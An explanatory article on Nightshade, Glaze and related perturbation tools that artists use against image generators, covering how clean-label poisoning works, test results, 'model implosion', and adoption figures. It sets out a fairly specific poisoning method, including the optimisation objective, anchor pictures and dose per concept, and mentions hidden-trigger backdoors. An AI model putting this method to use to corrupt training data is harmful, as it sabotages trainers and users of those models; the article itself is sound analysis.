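# Nightshade and other image-poisoning tools used by artists: what kind of data corruption do they produce?

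## What are these tools, and what do artists want from them?

Nightshade and Glaze are free programs that make small changes to a digital picture so that an image generator trained on it learns something false. Computer scientists at the University of Chicago wrote both, and illustrators, painters and photographers run them on their own work before posting it online. The picture looks much the same to a person afterwards, though the changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, according to the university's page on Glaze. Other research groups have published similar programs, including Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and PhotoGuard. Each program adds a perturbation, which is a set of small pixel adjustments computed to alter how a model interprets the picture. An "altered" picture has gone through any of these programs, and a "shaded" picture has gone through Nightshade.

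### How image generators learn from scraped pictures

The programs are aimed at text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. Trainers, the companies or hobbyists who collect pictures and train these models, need an enormous number of pictures with captions and take most of them from the web. The caption is often the "alt text", a written description that a web page attaches to a picture. LAION, the public collection used to train the popular open model Stable Diffusion, holds about 5 billion pictures from 3 billion web pages, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced that program. The collectors of such datasets typically remove only pictures whose captions are very short or score badly on an automatic test of how well the words fit the picture, so copyrighted art stays in.

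A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of nearly 800,000 numbers, and most current generators work on a compressed version of it. An image encoder, or feature extractor, turns the picture *x* into a shorter list of numbers, Φ(*x*), which works like a set of coordinates in a "feature space". Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here's How It Works* compares this space to a map on which related things lie close together. During training, another component, G, takes the caption *s* and predicts coordinates, G(*s*). Training adjusts G over a huge number of captioned pictures until G(*s*) is close to Φ(*x*). After enough captioned photographs of dogs, G maps the word "dog" to the region where the encoder puts dogs. When a user later types a prompt, G predicts coordinates from it and a decoder turns them into pixels. In a diffusion model such as Stable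 Diffusion, G makes its prediction by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the prompt.

The generator therefore learns from coordinates, not from the picture as a person sees it. A perturbation that moves the coordinates a long way changes what the generator learns, even if it barely changes the visible picture. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation (2023)* traced most of the effect of such perturbations to the encoder, and much less to the component that removes noise. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so anyone with a decent laptop can compute a perturbation against it.

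People train image models on pictures at two very different scales. Base training builds or updates a general model using a large scraped collection. For Stable Diffusion, Shan and colleagues put the cost at about $600,000 and more than 277 months of computing time on a single high-end graphics processor. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a few pictures, usually to add one subject or style. Shan and colleagues found that 20 pieces by an artist can be enough, and that fine-tuning took 18.3 minutes on average on an ordinary consumer graphics card. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual methods in *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*. DreamBooth adjusts the model itself on a handful of pictures, with a correction to preserve what it had already learned. LoRA leaves the original model frozen and trains small added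 layers, and Textual Inversion trains only a new made-up word that stands for the subject.

Artists have had their styles copied through both base training and fine-tuning. Anyone could ask an early generator for a painting "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a Polish artist, and get one, because its base training had included many of his works with his name in the caption. This doesn't work for less famous artists, so the copyist has to fine-tune a model on their work. In the first well-known incident, a Reddit user did this with the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and then gave the resulting model away.

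### Poison with a false caption and poison with a true one

Data poisoning means deliberately adding examples to a training set so that a model trained on it goes wrong in a way the poisoner has chosen. There is a crude way and a subtle way to do this with captioned pictures. Shawn Shan, a graduate researcher and the lead student author of the Nightshade paper, explained both to Keegan in the interview *Meet Nightshade*.

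The crude way to poison a model is to post a picture of a cat with the alt text "a picture of a dog". If enough people do so, the model starts to connect the word "dog" with cats. Shan called these mislabeled images fairly easy to remove, since a person or software can detect that the text and picture don't match. Dataset collectors already run an automatic check for such mismatches.

The subtle way leaves the caption true. The picture shows a cat and the caption reads "cat", but a perturbation moves the picture's coordinates into the region of dogs. A person who checks the pair finds nothing wrong with it, yet training on it pushes the model to associate the word "cat" with dog features. Researchers call the crude kind dirty-label poison and the subtle kind clean-label poison. The artists' tools that work through training use clean-label poison.

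Earlier work on small perturbations that fool image models mostly attacked finished models that the attacker could query or copy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models (2025)* points out that Glaze and Nightshade have to work on a model that somebody will train in the future, with a design and settings that the artist does not know. The perturbation also has to be faint enough for artists to accept, and it has to survive any resizing or filtering of the picture before training.

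### What each tool is for

The tools look alike but have different purposes. *StyleProtect (2025)* sorts them by whether the unwanted user edits the picture with a frozen model or fine-tunes a model on it. PhotoGuard is meant for the first case, in which someone takes a photograph from the web and asks a generator to change part of it. One of its two methods pushes the photograph's coordinates toward those of noise or a random pattern, so that the generator has little to work from and the edit fails. PhotoGuard's perturbation resembles Glaze's, but it does not poison anything because no training takes place.

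Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth protect against fine-tuning on one person's pictures. Glaze is for artists whose style somebody wants to copy. Given an artwork *x*, it uses an existing generator to repaint the work in a clearly different target style *T*, which keeps the subject and yields a guide picture Ω(*x*, *T*). It then searches for the perturbation δ that brings the artwork as near as possible to the guide picture in feature space, while a limit *p* caps the visible change:

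minimise Dist( Φ(*x* + δ), Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)) ) subject to |δ| < *p*

A model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures connects the artist's name with a shifted style and produces that style when prompted for her work. The guide picture has the same subject as the original, so the small change allowed to the image goes toward altering the style rather than moving the hills or the faces. For a new user, the program picks the target style *T* at random from styles at a moderate distance from her own, between the 50th and 75th percentile of the candidates. It works best if she uses the same target for all her work.

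*Mist* (2023) covers a wider range of methods, with tests against Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and image-to-image generation. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) is mainly for people who fear that someone will train a model on photographs of them.

How well these tools work depends on how many of a person's pictures are altered. In the Anti-DreamBooth experiments, which used four pictures at a time for fine-tuning, the protection held when two were clean but weakened when more were. In 2023 surveys by Glaze's developers, over 93% of artists judged the protection successful, and 87.2% still did when only a quarter of an artist's online work had been treated with Glaze. Outside researchers have since published attacks on Glaze. On its Glaze page, the university lists two of them and concedes that the tool is "not a permanent solution".

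In these cases the artist has some control over the proportion, because the pictures that matter are her own, but she has no such control over a base model. According to the university's page, Glaze does little or nothing for a style that is already in a base model, such as impressionism or a popular kind of anime.

Nightshade targets the training of base models. It is meant to corrupt a concept, which is a word for an object or style such as "dog" or "fantasy art", so that the model shows something else when a user asks for it. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* gives the example of teaching a model that a car has four legs and a tail, like a cow. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping* describes Nightshade as working best when a group of artists uses it against the same model, whereas an artist can use Glaze alone. A group helps because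 any one illustrator supplies only a tiny share of the world's pictures of a common object such as a car.

Nightshade does not protect an artist's style from mimicry. When the application came out, the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advised artists at risk of mimicry not to post work treated only with Nightshade, and to run Nightshade first and then Glaze. Mignon Zakuga, a book cover illustrator interviewed by Scientific American, does this with every piece.

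### Where the Chicago project came from

In 2022 artists began writing to Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, two computer scientists at the University of Chicago who had earlier built Fawkes, a program that alters photographs to defeat facial recognition. The artists asked whether Fawkes would protect their style. It would not, because a face recognition model keeps little except what identifies a person, while an image generator's encoder has to keep enough to rebuild the whole picture, and shifting all of that information takes a much larger perturbation. When Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes on artworks, it performed poorly even when the changes were visible.

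The group joined artists' online meetings and worked with several professionals, including Karla Ortiz, lead plaintiff in a class action against AI art companies. Zhao told the news agency AFP (via TRT World) that the team built Glaze in four months. The team released it in March 2023, published the Nightshade paper that October, and released the Nightshade application on January 18, 2024. Glaze is free, but the team keeps its code closed to make the tool's effects harder to undo. The team still maintains Glaze, and the University of Chicago's *Glaze* home page offers version 2.2.

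### What the artists want

The Glaze team surveyed 1,207 people for its paper, nearly all of them professional or part-time artists. The survey spread through artists' own networks, which probably favoured people who already disliked AI art. Among the artists, 97% expected image generators to reduce some artists' job security. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down, which could lose them business if they find customers by showing samples. To the researchers' surprise, much of the anger was about trainers taking pictures without permission or payment, and one respondent would have had "no problem" with a generator whose makers asked and paid. Other artists don't want their work used for training on any terms. The title of *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender (2026)*, an interview study with queer artists, expresses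 that position, though its participants may have been more hostile to the technology than artists in general.

Artists can ask AI companies not to collect their work through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers (programs that visit sites and download their content) that should stay out. Compliance is voluntary. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many lacked the technical means to edit the file for their own pages, and most did not trust AI companies to obey it. That distrust was partly misplaced, since most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed the file on the researchers' test sites, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, though ByteDance's did not. A separate "noai" tag, proposed by the art site DeviantArt, appeared on only 17 of the 10,000 most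 popular sites. Shan and Zhao also co-wrote this study, but the crawler tests are simple enough for anyone with a website to repeat.

Nightshade's developers present the program as an answer to trainers who ignore such requests. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines (2024)* quotes a statement in which they said they did not want to destroy models, but to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data". Each scraped picture is meant to add a small cost, until buying a licence becomes a sensible alternative. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Zhao compared this to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. The same reasoning explains why the user guide recommends that artists not label pictures treated with Nightshade, since trainers could then skip those pictures and take others.

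Shan told Keegan that artists "also win" if trainers learn to recognise shaded pictures and throw them out, since the pictures then stay out of training. On this account, Nightshade fails only if trainers can keep using the pictures without harm or extra cost. But if an artist posts a shaded picture on a site whose robots.txt she cannot edit, it will reach trainers who obey that file as well as those she means to punish. Some users also hope to do more than raise trainers' costs. The illustrator Paloma McClain, who found that trainers had used her art without credit or payment, told AFP that she expected "a noticeable effect" if enough artists circulated poisoned pictures.

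Artists who use these tools are data poisoners in the plain sense, but they look unlike the poisoners in the theory of corrupted data, which describes poisoners by what they can change in the training set and what they know when they change it. A Nightshade user can change only her own pictures, has to decide on the change before she posts them, and never sees the training set they end up in. But she runs software built by specialists who studied the encoders that trainers use, and many strangers run the same software. Where do these artists fit in that theory?

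## How does Nightshade poison a model, and how well did it work in tests?

In October 2023, Nightshade's developers reported that about a hundred poisoned images could change what a base model draws, even though such a model learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Their paper, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, describes an attack that targets one word at a time. Its results, and nearly all later evidence on how well the poison works, come from models that were current in 2023 and 2024.

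### Few pictures per concept

The developers examined LAION-Aesthetic, a set of the better-looking pictures in LAION that is often used for training. Its 600 million pictures had captions containing 22,833 different English words. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. Even "night", a common word in prompts, appeared in only 0.22%.

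A picture of a husky can teach a model about dogs even if its caption doesn't include the word "dog", so the developers also counted pictures whose captions used related words. They used a text encoder, which assigns coordinates to words, and treated two words as related if the distance between them was under 4.8, a threshold based on the distances between known synonyms. By this count, over 92% of concepts still each had fewer than 0.2% of the pictures.

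The developers call this "concept sparsity". A poison aimed at "dog" competes almost entirely with the other pictures that teach the model about dogs. There are even fewer of these when a trainer updates a finished model. If a concept makes up 0.2% of the collection, a batch of 100,000 pairs would contain about 200 pictures related to it.

### From "dog" to "cat" in three steps

To make poisoned images, the developers start with ordinary captioned pictures and a public image generator. They pick a concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and a target concept, such as "cat".

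The developers first use the text encoder to score each caption in the pool by how close it is to the word "dog". A caption like "a photo of a dog" scores high, and a long one about a family picnic with a dog scores lower. They then pick as many as they need at random from the 5,000 highest-scoring captions, so that a trainer who knows the method cannot repeat it and get the same poisons. Each caption comes with its original picture, a real photograph of a dog.

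Next, they ask the generator for "a photo of a cat" once for each poisoned image they want to make. For an art style, they ask for a painting in that style. The resulting images are called anchor pictures. Photographs of real cats would also work, but they vary more, and in some the cat is partly hidden. A generator asked only for a cat usually draws a typical one in plain view.

In the third step, a program pairs each dog photograph with one anchor and searches for a perturbation that moves the dog's coordinates toward the cat's:

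minimise ‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*a*)‖² + α · max( LPIPS(δ) − *p*, 0 )

*x* is the dog photograph, δ is the perturbation and *a* is the anchor picture of a cat. Φ is the image encoder, so the first term is the squared distance between the coordinates of the altered dog and those of the cat. LPIPS ("learned perceptual image patch similarity") estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person by comparing an image-recognition network's responses to the original and altered versions. *p* is the limit on that difference, which the developers set at 0.07, and α sets how heavily any excess counts.

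At the start, δ is close to zero and the first term is large. The program then adjusts the pixels in small steps that move the dog's coordinates toward the cat's. While LPIPS stays below 0.07, the second term is zero. If a step raises LPIPS to 0.09, the second term becomes 0.02α, and with a large enough α the following steps bring LPIPS back down. The finished picture still looks like the dog, but its coordinates are near the cat's.

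The released application does not need to search for captions because the artist supplies the image. It works from a one-word tag for the image's subject.

The third step resembles Glaze's method but aims at a different kind of picture. Glaze's guide picture has the same subject as the artwork, so a glazed painting of a dog would be a weak poison for the word "dog". Nightshade uses an anchor picture unrelated to the one it alters, and it shifts every poison for "dog" toward the same kind of anchor.

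### Why a few consistent pictures outweigh many varied ones

During training, each pair pulls the model's prediction for a caption, G(*s*), toward the coordinates of its picture, Φ(*x*). The pull is stronger when the two are further apart. A finished model already predicts ordinary dog photographs fairly well, so they pull weakly, and they pull in different directions, such as toward a husky in snow or a terrier on a sofa. The poisons all pull the same way, and they pull strongly because a cat's coordinates are far from the model's prediction for "dog".

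The developers chose short, plain captions and typical anchors with this in mind. It would have been better to measure each poison's pull directly and pick the ones with the greatest effect, but that requires access to the trainer's model and its other training data, which artists don't have.

### The tests on single concepts

The team tested the poison on four models. It trained one, a small latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the team updated each on 100,000 pairs from LAION. The poisons targeted 121 concepts (91 everyday objects, such as "dog" and "car", and 30 art styles). After training, the team prompted each model with the poisoned concept and classified the output using CLIP, a model that scores how well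 a picture fits a text. An attack succeeded when CLIP matched the picture to the concept the poison was meant to produce instead. The team also had people judge the pictures.

The Nightshade paper first tested a crude poison, pictures of the target concept with false captions. In the model trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 clean pictures. Adding 500 falsely captioned ones gave a success rate of 77% by CLIP and 82% by human ratings, and adding 1,000 gave 92% and 98%. These results support the argument about consistency, because a model that reproduced its training pictures in proportion would have produced the wrong thing less than one time in five with 500 poisoned pictures.

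The finished models had already learned each concept from nearly a million pictures on average, and they were somewhat harder to change. The success rate reached about 85% with 750 false captions and passed 90% with 1,000.

Nightshade needed far fewer poisoned images. With 50, its success rate was already 70–80%. On SDXL, the rate reached 85% with 100 poisoned images, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300. In the paper's sample pictures, dogs have distorted bodies after 50 poisoned images, and a prompt for a dog produces a cat after 300.

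These are large effects for so few pictures, but the test conditions favoured the poison. The developers selected the captions, and every poisoned picture reached the training set intact. For the three finished models, the poison was in the last data they trained on, which included few clean pictures of the same concept. Results from a model trained on a million pairs also may not hold for one trained on 600 million. Nobody has trained a full-size base model from scratch with shaded pictures mixed in, so the figure of 100 poisons applies to updating a model, not to its original training.

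### Other models, related words and later training

Since an artist cannot know which model a trainer will use, the team made poisoned images with each of its four models and tested them on all four. With 200 poisoned images, the success rate was above 72% in every combination.

Some of this transfer is unsurprising, because many of these models share parts. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the early Stable Diffusion models all use the same image encoder, that version 2 kept that encoder and changed only the decoder, and that SDXL retrained the encoder on better pictures without changing its design. A perturbation that works on one of these models therefore has a good chance of working on another. DeepFloyd, however, generates pixels directly instead of working on a compressed version, so there is no obvious reason for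 a perturbation aimed at Stable Diffusion's encoder to make DeepFloyd process the image as a cat. The DeepFloyd result is the transfer result that most needs replicating.

The damage also spread to words that the team had not targeted. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* calls this "spillover" and attributes it to the shared structure of the embedding space, where related words lie close together. After the team poisoned "dog" in SDXL, prompts for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf" went wrong too. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons and for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator, although neither prompt contains the poisoned words. The team measured the spread by sorting about 2,000 concepts by their distance from the poisoned one, using the same scale on which synonyms lie within 4.8:

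| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range (average) | Success with 100 poisons | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Because the poison spreads to other concepts, trainers could not remove the problem by blocking only the word "dog". But the spread was limited. More than 1,900 of the 2,000 concepts were hardly affected, and the 5% may be mostly CLIP's own errors.

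Two poisons can act in the same prompt. When the team poisoned both "dog" and "fantasy art" in one model, a prompt that combined them produced the wrong animal in the wrong style.

The poison persisted when the team continued training a poisoned model on clean image-caption pairs. After 200,000 pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Concept sparsity probably also explains part of this, because if the poisoned concept made up 0.2% of the data, only about 400 of those pairs would have been related to it.

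### Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once

In a final experiment on SDXL, the team poisoned 100, 250 and then 500 concepts at the same time, with 100 poison samples for each concept, and tested the model on general prompts. The alignment score in the table is CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its prompt. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower value is better.

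| Poisoned concepts | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |

For comparison, the team reported an alignment score of 0.26 for AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, and 0.20 for random noise. So with 500 poisoned concepts, SDXL's pictures had almost no relation to the prompts, including prompts for concepts the team had not poisoned.

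The experiment needed 50,000 poisoned pictures for 500 concepts, half the number of clean pairs in one of the team's updates. No single artist could supply that many, and a large group of artists could do so only if their work made up a large part of what a trainer collected.

### An explanation for the collapse

The Nightshade paper reported the collapse but did not explain it. Ding and colleagues, from the same Chicago group, named it "model implosion" and looked for the cause in cross-attention, the part of a generator that connects the words of a prompt with regions of the picture. They could map the regions that the model associated with any word in a prompt. In a healthy model, the map for "bird" shows the outline of a bird.

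The researchers first poisoned a single concept. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, 200 of which linked "bird" with the features of chandeliers, and the map for "bird" then showed a chandelier. In another copy of the model, they linked "fish" with bicycles instead, and "bird" still produced a bird, so this dose corrupted only the targeted concept.

The researchers then poisoned between 100 and 500 common nouns at once, with only 40 poison samples each, and examined "seashell" and "balloon", two unpoisoned words unrelated to any of the poisoned ones. As the number of poisoned nouns grew, the maps for both words turned into scattered noise and the pictures became incoherent.

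Their explanation treats training as a matching problem. One network of points represents all possible captions and another represents all possible pictures, with similar points close together in each. The model has to learn from the training pairs which caption point corresponds to which picture point. This is easy when similar captions go with similar pictures, because the two networks then have nearly the same shape. Every poisoned concept adds training pairs that break this pattern.

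Ding and colleagues measure the trouble with a quantity they call alignment difficulty. For a training set of *N* pairs, each with a picture *x* and a caption *y*, it is

AD = *w* · (average of *D*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)) + (1 − *w*) · (average of |*D*(*xᵢ*, *xₖ*) − *D*(*yᵢ*, *yₖ*)|)

The first average, over all *N* pairs, measures how badly each picture fits its own caption. The second, over all combinations of two pairs, *i* and *k*, measures whether similar pictures have similar captions. *D* is a distance between CLIP coordinates, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the weight *w* is 0.8 in the experiments.

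If only one concept in the training data is poisoned, the poisoned samples are a tiny part of the whole and AD barely changes. On this account, the poisoned data are about as easy to learn as clean data, so the model learns the false link accurately and the other concepts stay intact. AD rises when many concepts are poisoned. "Dog" is now paired with cats, "cat" with cakes and "hat" with cars, and each word is also paired with its true pictures and those of its neighbours. Ding and colleagues argue that past some point the model can no longer represent all these links and uses a blend of them instead. A blend of the coordinates of unrelated things may not match any sensible picture, so the decoder produces noise.

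Ding and colleagues prove that, if the concepts start out well separated, the poison can be arranged so that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts. The claim that a high AD makes the model fall back on a blend is a conjecture, and their theory doesn't specify the AD at which the collapse should begin.

### How well the explanation fits the experiments

To test it, they updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of 50,000 image-caption pairs, then had it generate pictures of 1,000 common nouns, half of them from the group they had poisoned. One series of sets used pictures perturbed with Nightshade's published code, and another used false captions. The table gives the share of generated pictures that matched the prompt.

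| Poisoned concepts | Poison as a share of the training set | Correct, perturbed pictures | Correct, false captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 72.6% | 65.4% |
| 250 | 20% | 62.0% | 43.3% |
| 500 | 40% | 56.6% | 35.7% |

Within each series, AD rose and the output got worse, as the theory predicts. Ding and colleagues also found that poisoning 500 rarer nouns with false captions did almost the same damage to unpoisoned concepts as poisoning the 500 most common ones.

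The paper calls 40 poisons per concept a "weak" attack, which is fair for any one concept, but the poison made up between 8% and 40% of the whole training set. The paper's measure of correctness also somewhat exaggerates the fall. A picture counts as correct if its CLIP score exceeds 0.236, a threshold set so that 90% of a clean model's pictures would pass. The clean model's average was only slightly higher, at 0.273, so a modest drop in the average pushes many pictures below the threshold. If the scores stayed as spread out as before, an average of about 0.24 would be enough to produce the 56.6% correct in the last row.

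With so few poisoned pictures per concept, the damage was also not specific to the poisoned concepts. When 100 concepts were poisoned with perturbed pictures, the model got 81% of its pictures right for the poisoned nouns and 71.7% for the others. It had become worse at drawing in general, rather than learning to draw a cat when asked for a dog. An artist who hopes to corrupt one concept needs many poisoned pictures of it, but a few for each of many concepts can cause general damage.

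AD has a weakness too, because its values are not comparable between the two kinds of poison. Perturbed pictures of 500 concepts gave an AD of 0.465 and 56.6% correct pictures. False captions for 100 concepts gave a slightly higher AD, 0.470, but the model did better, with 65.4% correct. This is probably because Ding and colleagues compute AD from CLIP's coordinates, whereas Nightshade's perturbation targets the generator's own encoder. CLIP still encodes a perturbed dog picture mostly as a dog, so AD underestimates how wrong the picture is in the generator's encoding.

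Tests on two smaller datasets help to show when the collapse occurs. CIFAR10 has only ten kinds of picture, and poisoning some of them did not ruin the others, perhaps because a model can easily memorise ten links between captions and pictures, true or false. ImageNet has 1,000 kinds. When Ding and colleagues poisoned ten of them with false captions, the model drew those ten correctly only 1.3% of the time and the rest 72.4% of the time, close to the clean model's 73.5%. When they poisoned 100 kinds, accuracy on the rest fell to 19%. But the small set they used for that update contained only poisoned pictures, so there were no clean ones to counteract the poison.

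Ding and colleagues also tried to repair the model that had collapsed after training on perturbed pictures of 500 concepts. Training it on 5,000 clean pairs raised the share of correct pictures from 56.6% to 66%, and 10,000 pairs raised it to 70.2%. Even 30,000 pairs raised it only to 73.3%, compared with 90% for the clean model. They conclude that a trainer would do better to go back to a copy saved before the poisoning. Large trainers normally keep such copies, so they can recover from a collapse, though it is still expensive.

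### Repeats by others, and newer models

As of October 2026, no group outside Chicago appears to have published a repeat of the basic experiment, which is to train a general model on data containing a known number of pictures altered by Nightshade and count how often it draws the wrong thing. Ding and colleagues repeated part of it, but some of them also co-wrote the Nightshade paper. They tested Nightshade's own code only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and used false captions instead for Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and a model trained from scratch on 150,000 image-caption pairs.

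Those tests suggest that the collapse is not limited to one model. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures that both fitted the prompt and passed a test of visual quality fell from 89.1% to 18.1%, and many of the failures were a single block of colour. For SDXL the share fell from 87.7% to 49.5%. Ding and colleagues say that both models are more vulnerable than Stable Diffusion 1.5, and suspect that unstable encoders or decoders are the cause. Their figures support the comparison for version 2.1, but for SDXL only at 100 concepts. At 250 and 500 concepts, version 1.5 did slightly worse than SDXL.

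Other researchers have mostly built on the Chicago results without checking them. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats implosion as an established problem and looks for ways an attacker could avoid it, so that a model planted with many hidden triggers keeps working. *LightShed*, from an independent group, tests whether software can recognise shaded pictures and remove the perturbation, not how much harm the pictures do in training.

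Newer generators may respond differently to Nightshade. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both from 2024, have new image encoders and replace the older denoising network with a transformer that processes words and picture together. The theory of Ding and colleagues covers the older design, which has separate cross-attention, and may not carry over. There seems to be no published test of Nightshade on the newer designs, but related attacks have been tested. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 that also gives pictures misleading coordinates, but it corrupts a later stage, in which a model learns which pictures people prefer. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), by Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, also from the Chicago group, includes experiments on FLUX. Their method fools the software that writes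 the captions, so that the model receives a false caption.

Captions have also changed. Wu and colleagues report that trainers now use vision-language models to write a detailed caption for each picture they collect. Such a model would probably still recognize the dog in a shaded picture of a dog, so the caption would still be accurate. But it would also mention details such as the sofa, the window and the light, and Nightshade's first step is meant to avoid such captions. It is unknown how much this weakens the poison.

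## How many artists use the tools, and how many altered pictures reach training sets?

By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, but nobody seems to have counted the altered pictures in any training set. Downloads are a poor guide to that number because several more steps must happen before a picture can poison a model, and researchers have measured very few of those steps.

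### Downloads

Nearly all the figures come from the Chicago team. Ben Zhao gave some to AFP and VentureBeat. *Poisoning the machine*, in University of Chicago Magazine, describes him giving others to the audience at a campus anime convention. Claire Fu gave another in an article for the university's computer science department. The combined figure for both programs comes from an April 2025 Forbes article and appears on the website of LightShed, the independent project that removes the programs' perturbations.

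| Date | Program | Downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Glaze | 1.6 million | TRT World (AFP) |
| January 2024 | Glaze | 2.2 million | VentureBeat |
| January 2024 (first five days) | Nightshade | 250,000 | VentureBeat |
| Around September 2024 | Glaze | 3.75 million | Fu |
| Around December 2024 | Glaze | 5 million | University of Chicago Magazine |
| Later, undated | Glaze | Almost 7 million | University of Chicago Magazine |
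| April 2025 | Both | 8.8 million | LightShed |

The team does not appear to have published a total for 2026. The Glaze home page shows no count, and a French article from April 2026, *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, still gives the figure of nearly nine million. If the last two rows of the table date from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for roughly two million downloads. So glazed pictures probably outnumber shaded ones, although only Nightshade is meant to corrupt a base model.

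Download counts don't show how many artists use the tools. An artist who installs Glaze on two computers, or downloads each new version, may be counted several times. The published figures don't separate repeat downloads from first ones, and they include people who tried the program once and researchers who wanted to break it. VentureBeat cites an official estimate of 2.67 million artists in the United States, less than a third of the combined download total. Zhao said that downloads seemed to come from all over the world, but his team had not looked up their locations.

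Some artists use Glaze without downloading it. Many artists' computers could not run the program, according to Fu, so the team built WebGlaze, a free service that runs in a browser. The team has handed out invitations to WebGlaze at artists' conventions, including about 500 at one event in October 2025, according to The Glaze Project's social media. Cara, a social network for artists that opposes AI training, added Glaze to its upload page in December 2023. It paused the feature for ordinary accounts in May 2024, after some people opened several accounts to get around the daily limit.

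### What artists report in surveys

The best figure on actual use comes from the survey in which Liu and colleagues also asked about robots.txt. Of the 203 respondents, 169 had taken some action because of AI art, and 71% of those used Glaze, which is about 120 people, or 59% of the whole sample. The survey gives no rate for Nightshade because the questionnaire, which listed Glaze as an option, did not list Nightshade. It came up only when respondents described other measures in their own words.

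The 59% is probably too high for artists in general. Liu and colleagues recruited through professional artists' social circles, Discord channels and social media groups, and asked respondents to pass the survey on. Artists in such groups are more likely than others to have heard of Glaze, and two of the study's authors helped to build it. The figure also doesn't measure how many pictures artists glaze, since an artist who had glazed one picture would have given the same answer as an artist who glazes everything.

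Newer surveys do not show how many artists use the tools. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, most of whom had to show a portfolio or similar proof of their work. Although 99% disliked generative AI, the paper gives no usage rate for either tool and describes the tools' usage patterns as understudied. Queen Mary University of London's *Ownership*, a page of results from a survey of creative workers, lists Nightshade, Glaze and Cara among the ways respondents protect their work. It gives no percentages, and some respondents doubted that such measures help.

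### From a download to a training set

After installing Nightshade, an artist still has to run it on a picture and post the result. The perturbation then has to survive whatever the website does to the file. Someone training a model has to collect the picture and keep it, and the caption has to name the concept that the poison targets.

Nobody has published the number of pictures a typical user alters. The work is slow and needs a decent computer. According to the University of Chicago, Nightshade's Windows version is a 2.6 GB download that then fetches about 4 GB more, and the program could not use a Mac's graphics processor until April 2024. *GLEAN* (2024), a project on removing Glaze's perturbations, estimated that glazing a large set of paintings from WikiArt would take four to seven months on one graphics card. An artist with a few new pictures a month can easily alter them all, but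 one with thousands of old pictures may leave most of them unaltered.

Liu and colleagues found that artists who worry about AI commonly post fewer pictures or post them at lower resolution. The artists most likely to use Nightshade may therefore put less work online than other artists. Unaltered copies of their older work may also still be online. No survey has asked artists how many altered pictures they have posted.

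Many websites shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, and trainers usually resize them again. The Nightshade paper reports that the poison withstood a range of defences in the laboratory. But nobody seems to have published a test of how much of the shift in coordinates remains after shaded pictures are posted to the sites artists use and downloaded again.

There is more evidence on scraping. Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 personal websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting companies, most of which don't let artists edit robots.txt. ArtStation, which hosted about a fifth of the sites, didn't use its robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, but it did give automated visitors a test similar to a CAPTCHA. Squarespace, which hosted another fifth, offered a setting that asks AI crawlers to stay out, and about 17% of its artists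 had turned it on. Most large companies' crawlers obey such requests, so they will miss some altered pictures.

Some artists have moved to Cara, which uses robots.txt and anti-scraping measures. PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Reddit user claimed to have scraped more than 12 million works from Cara for under $10. He later deleted the collection, and nobody has published how many of the pictures were glazed. The episode shows that a determined person can copy a site that artists chose for its protection, but not that the pictures were used to train a model.

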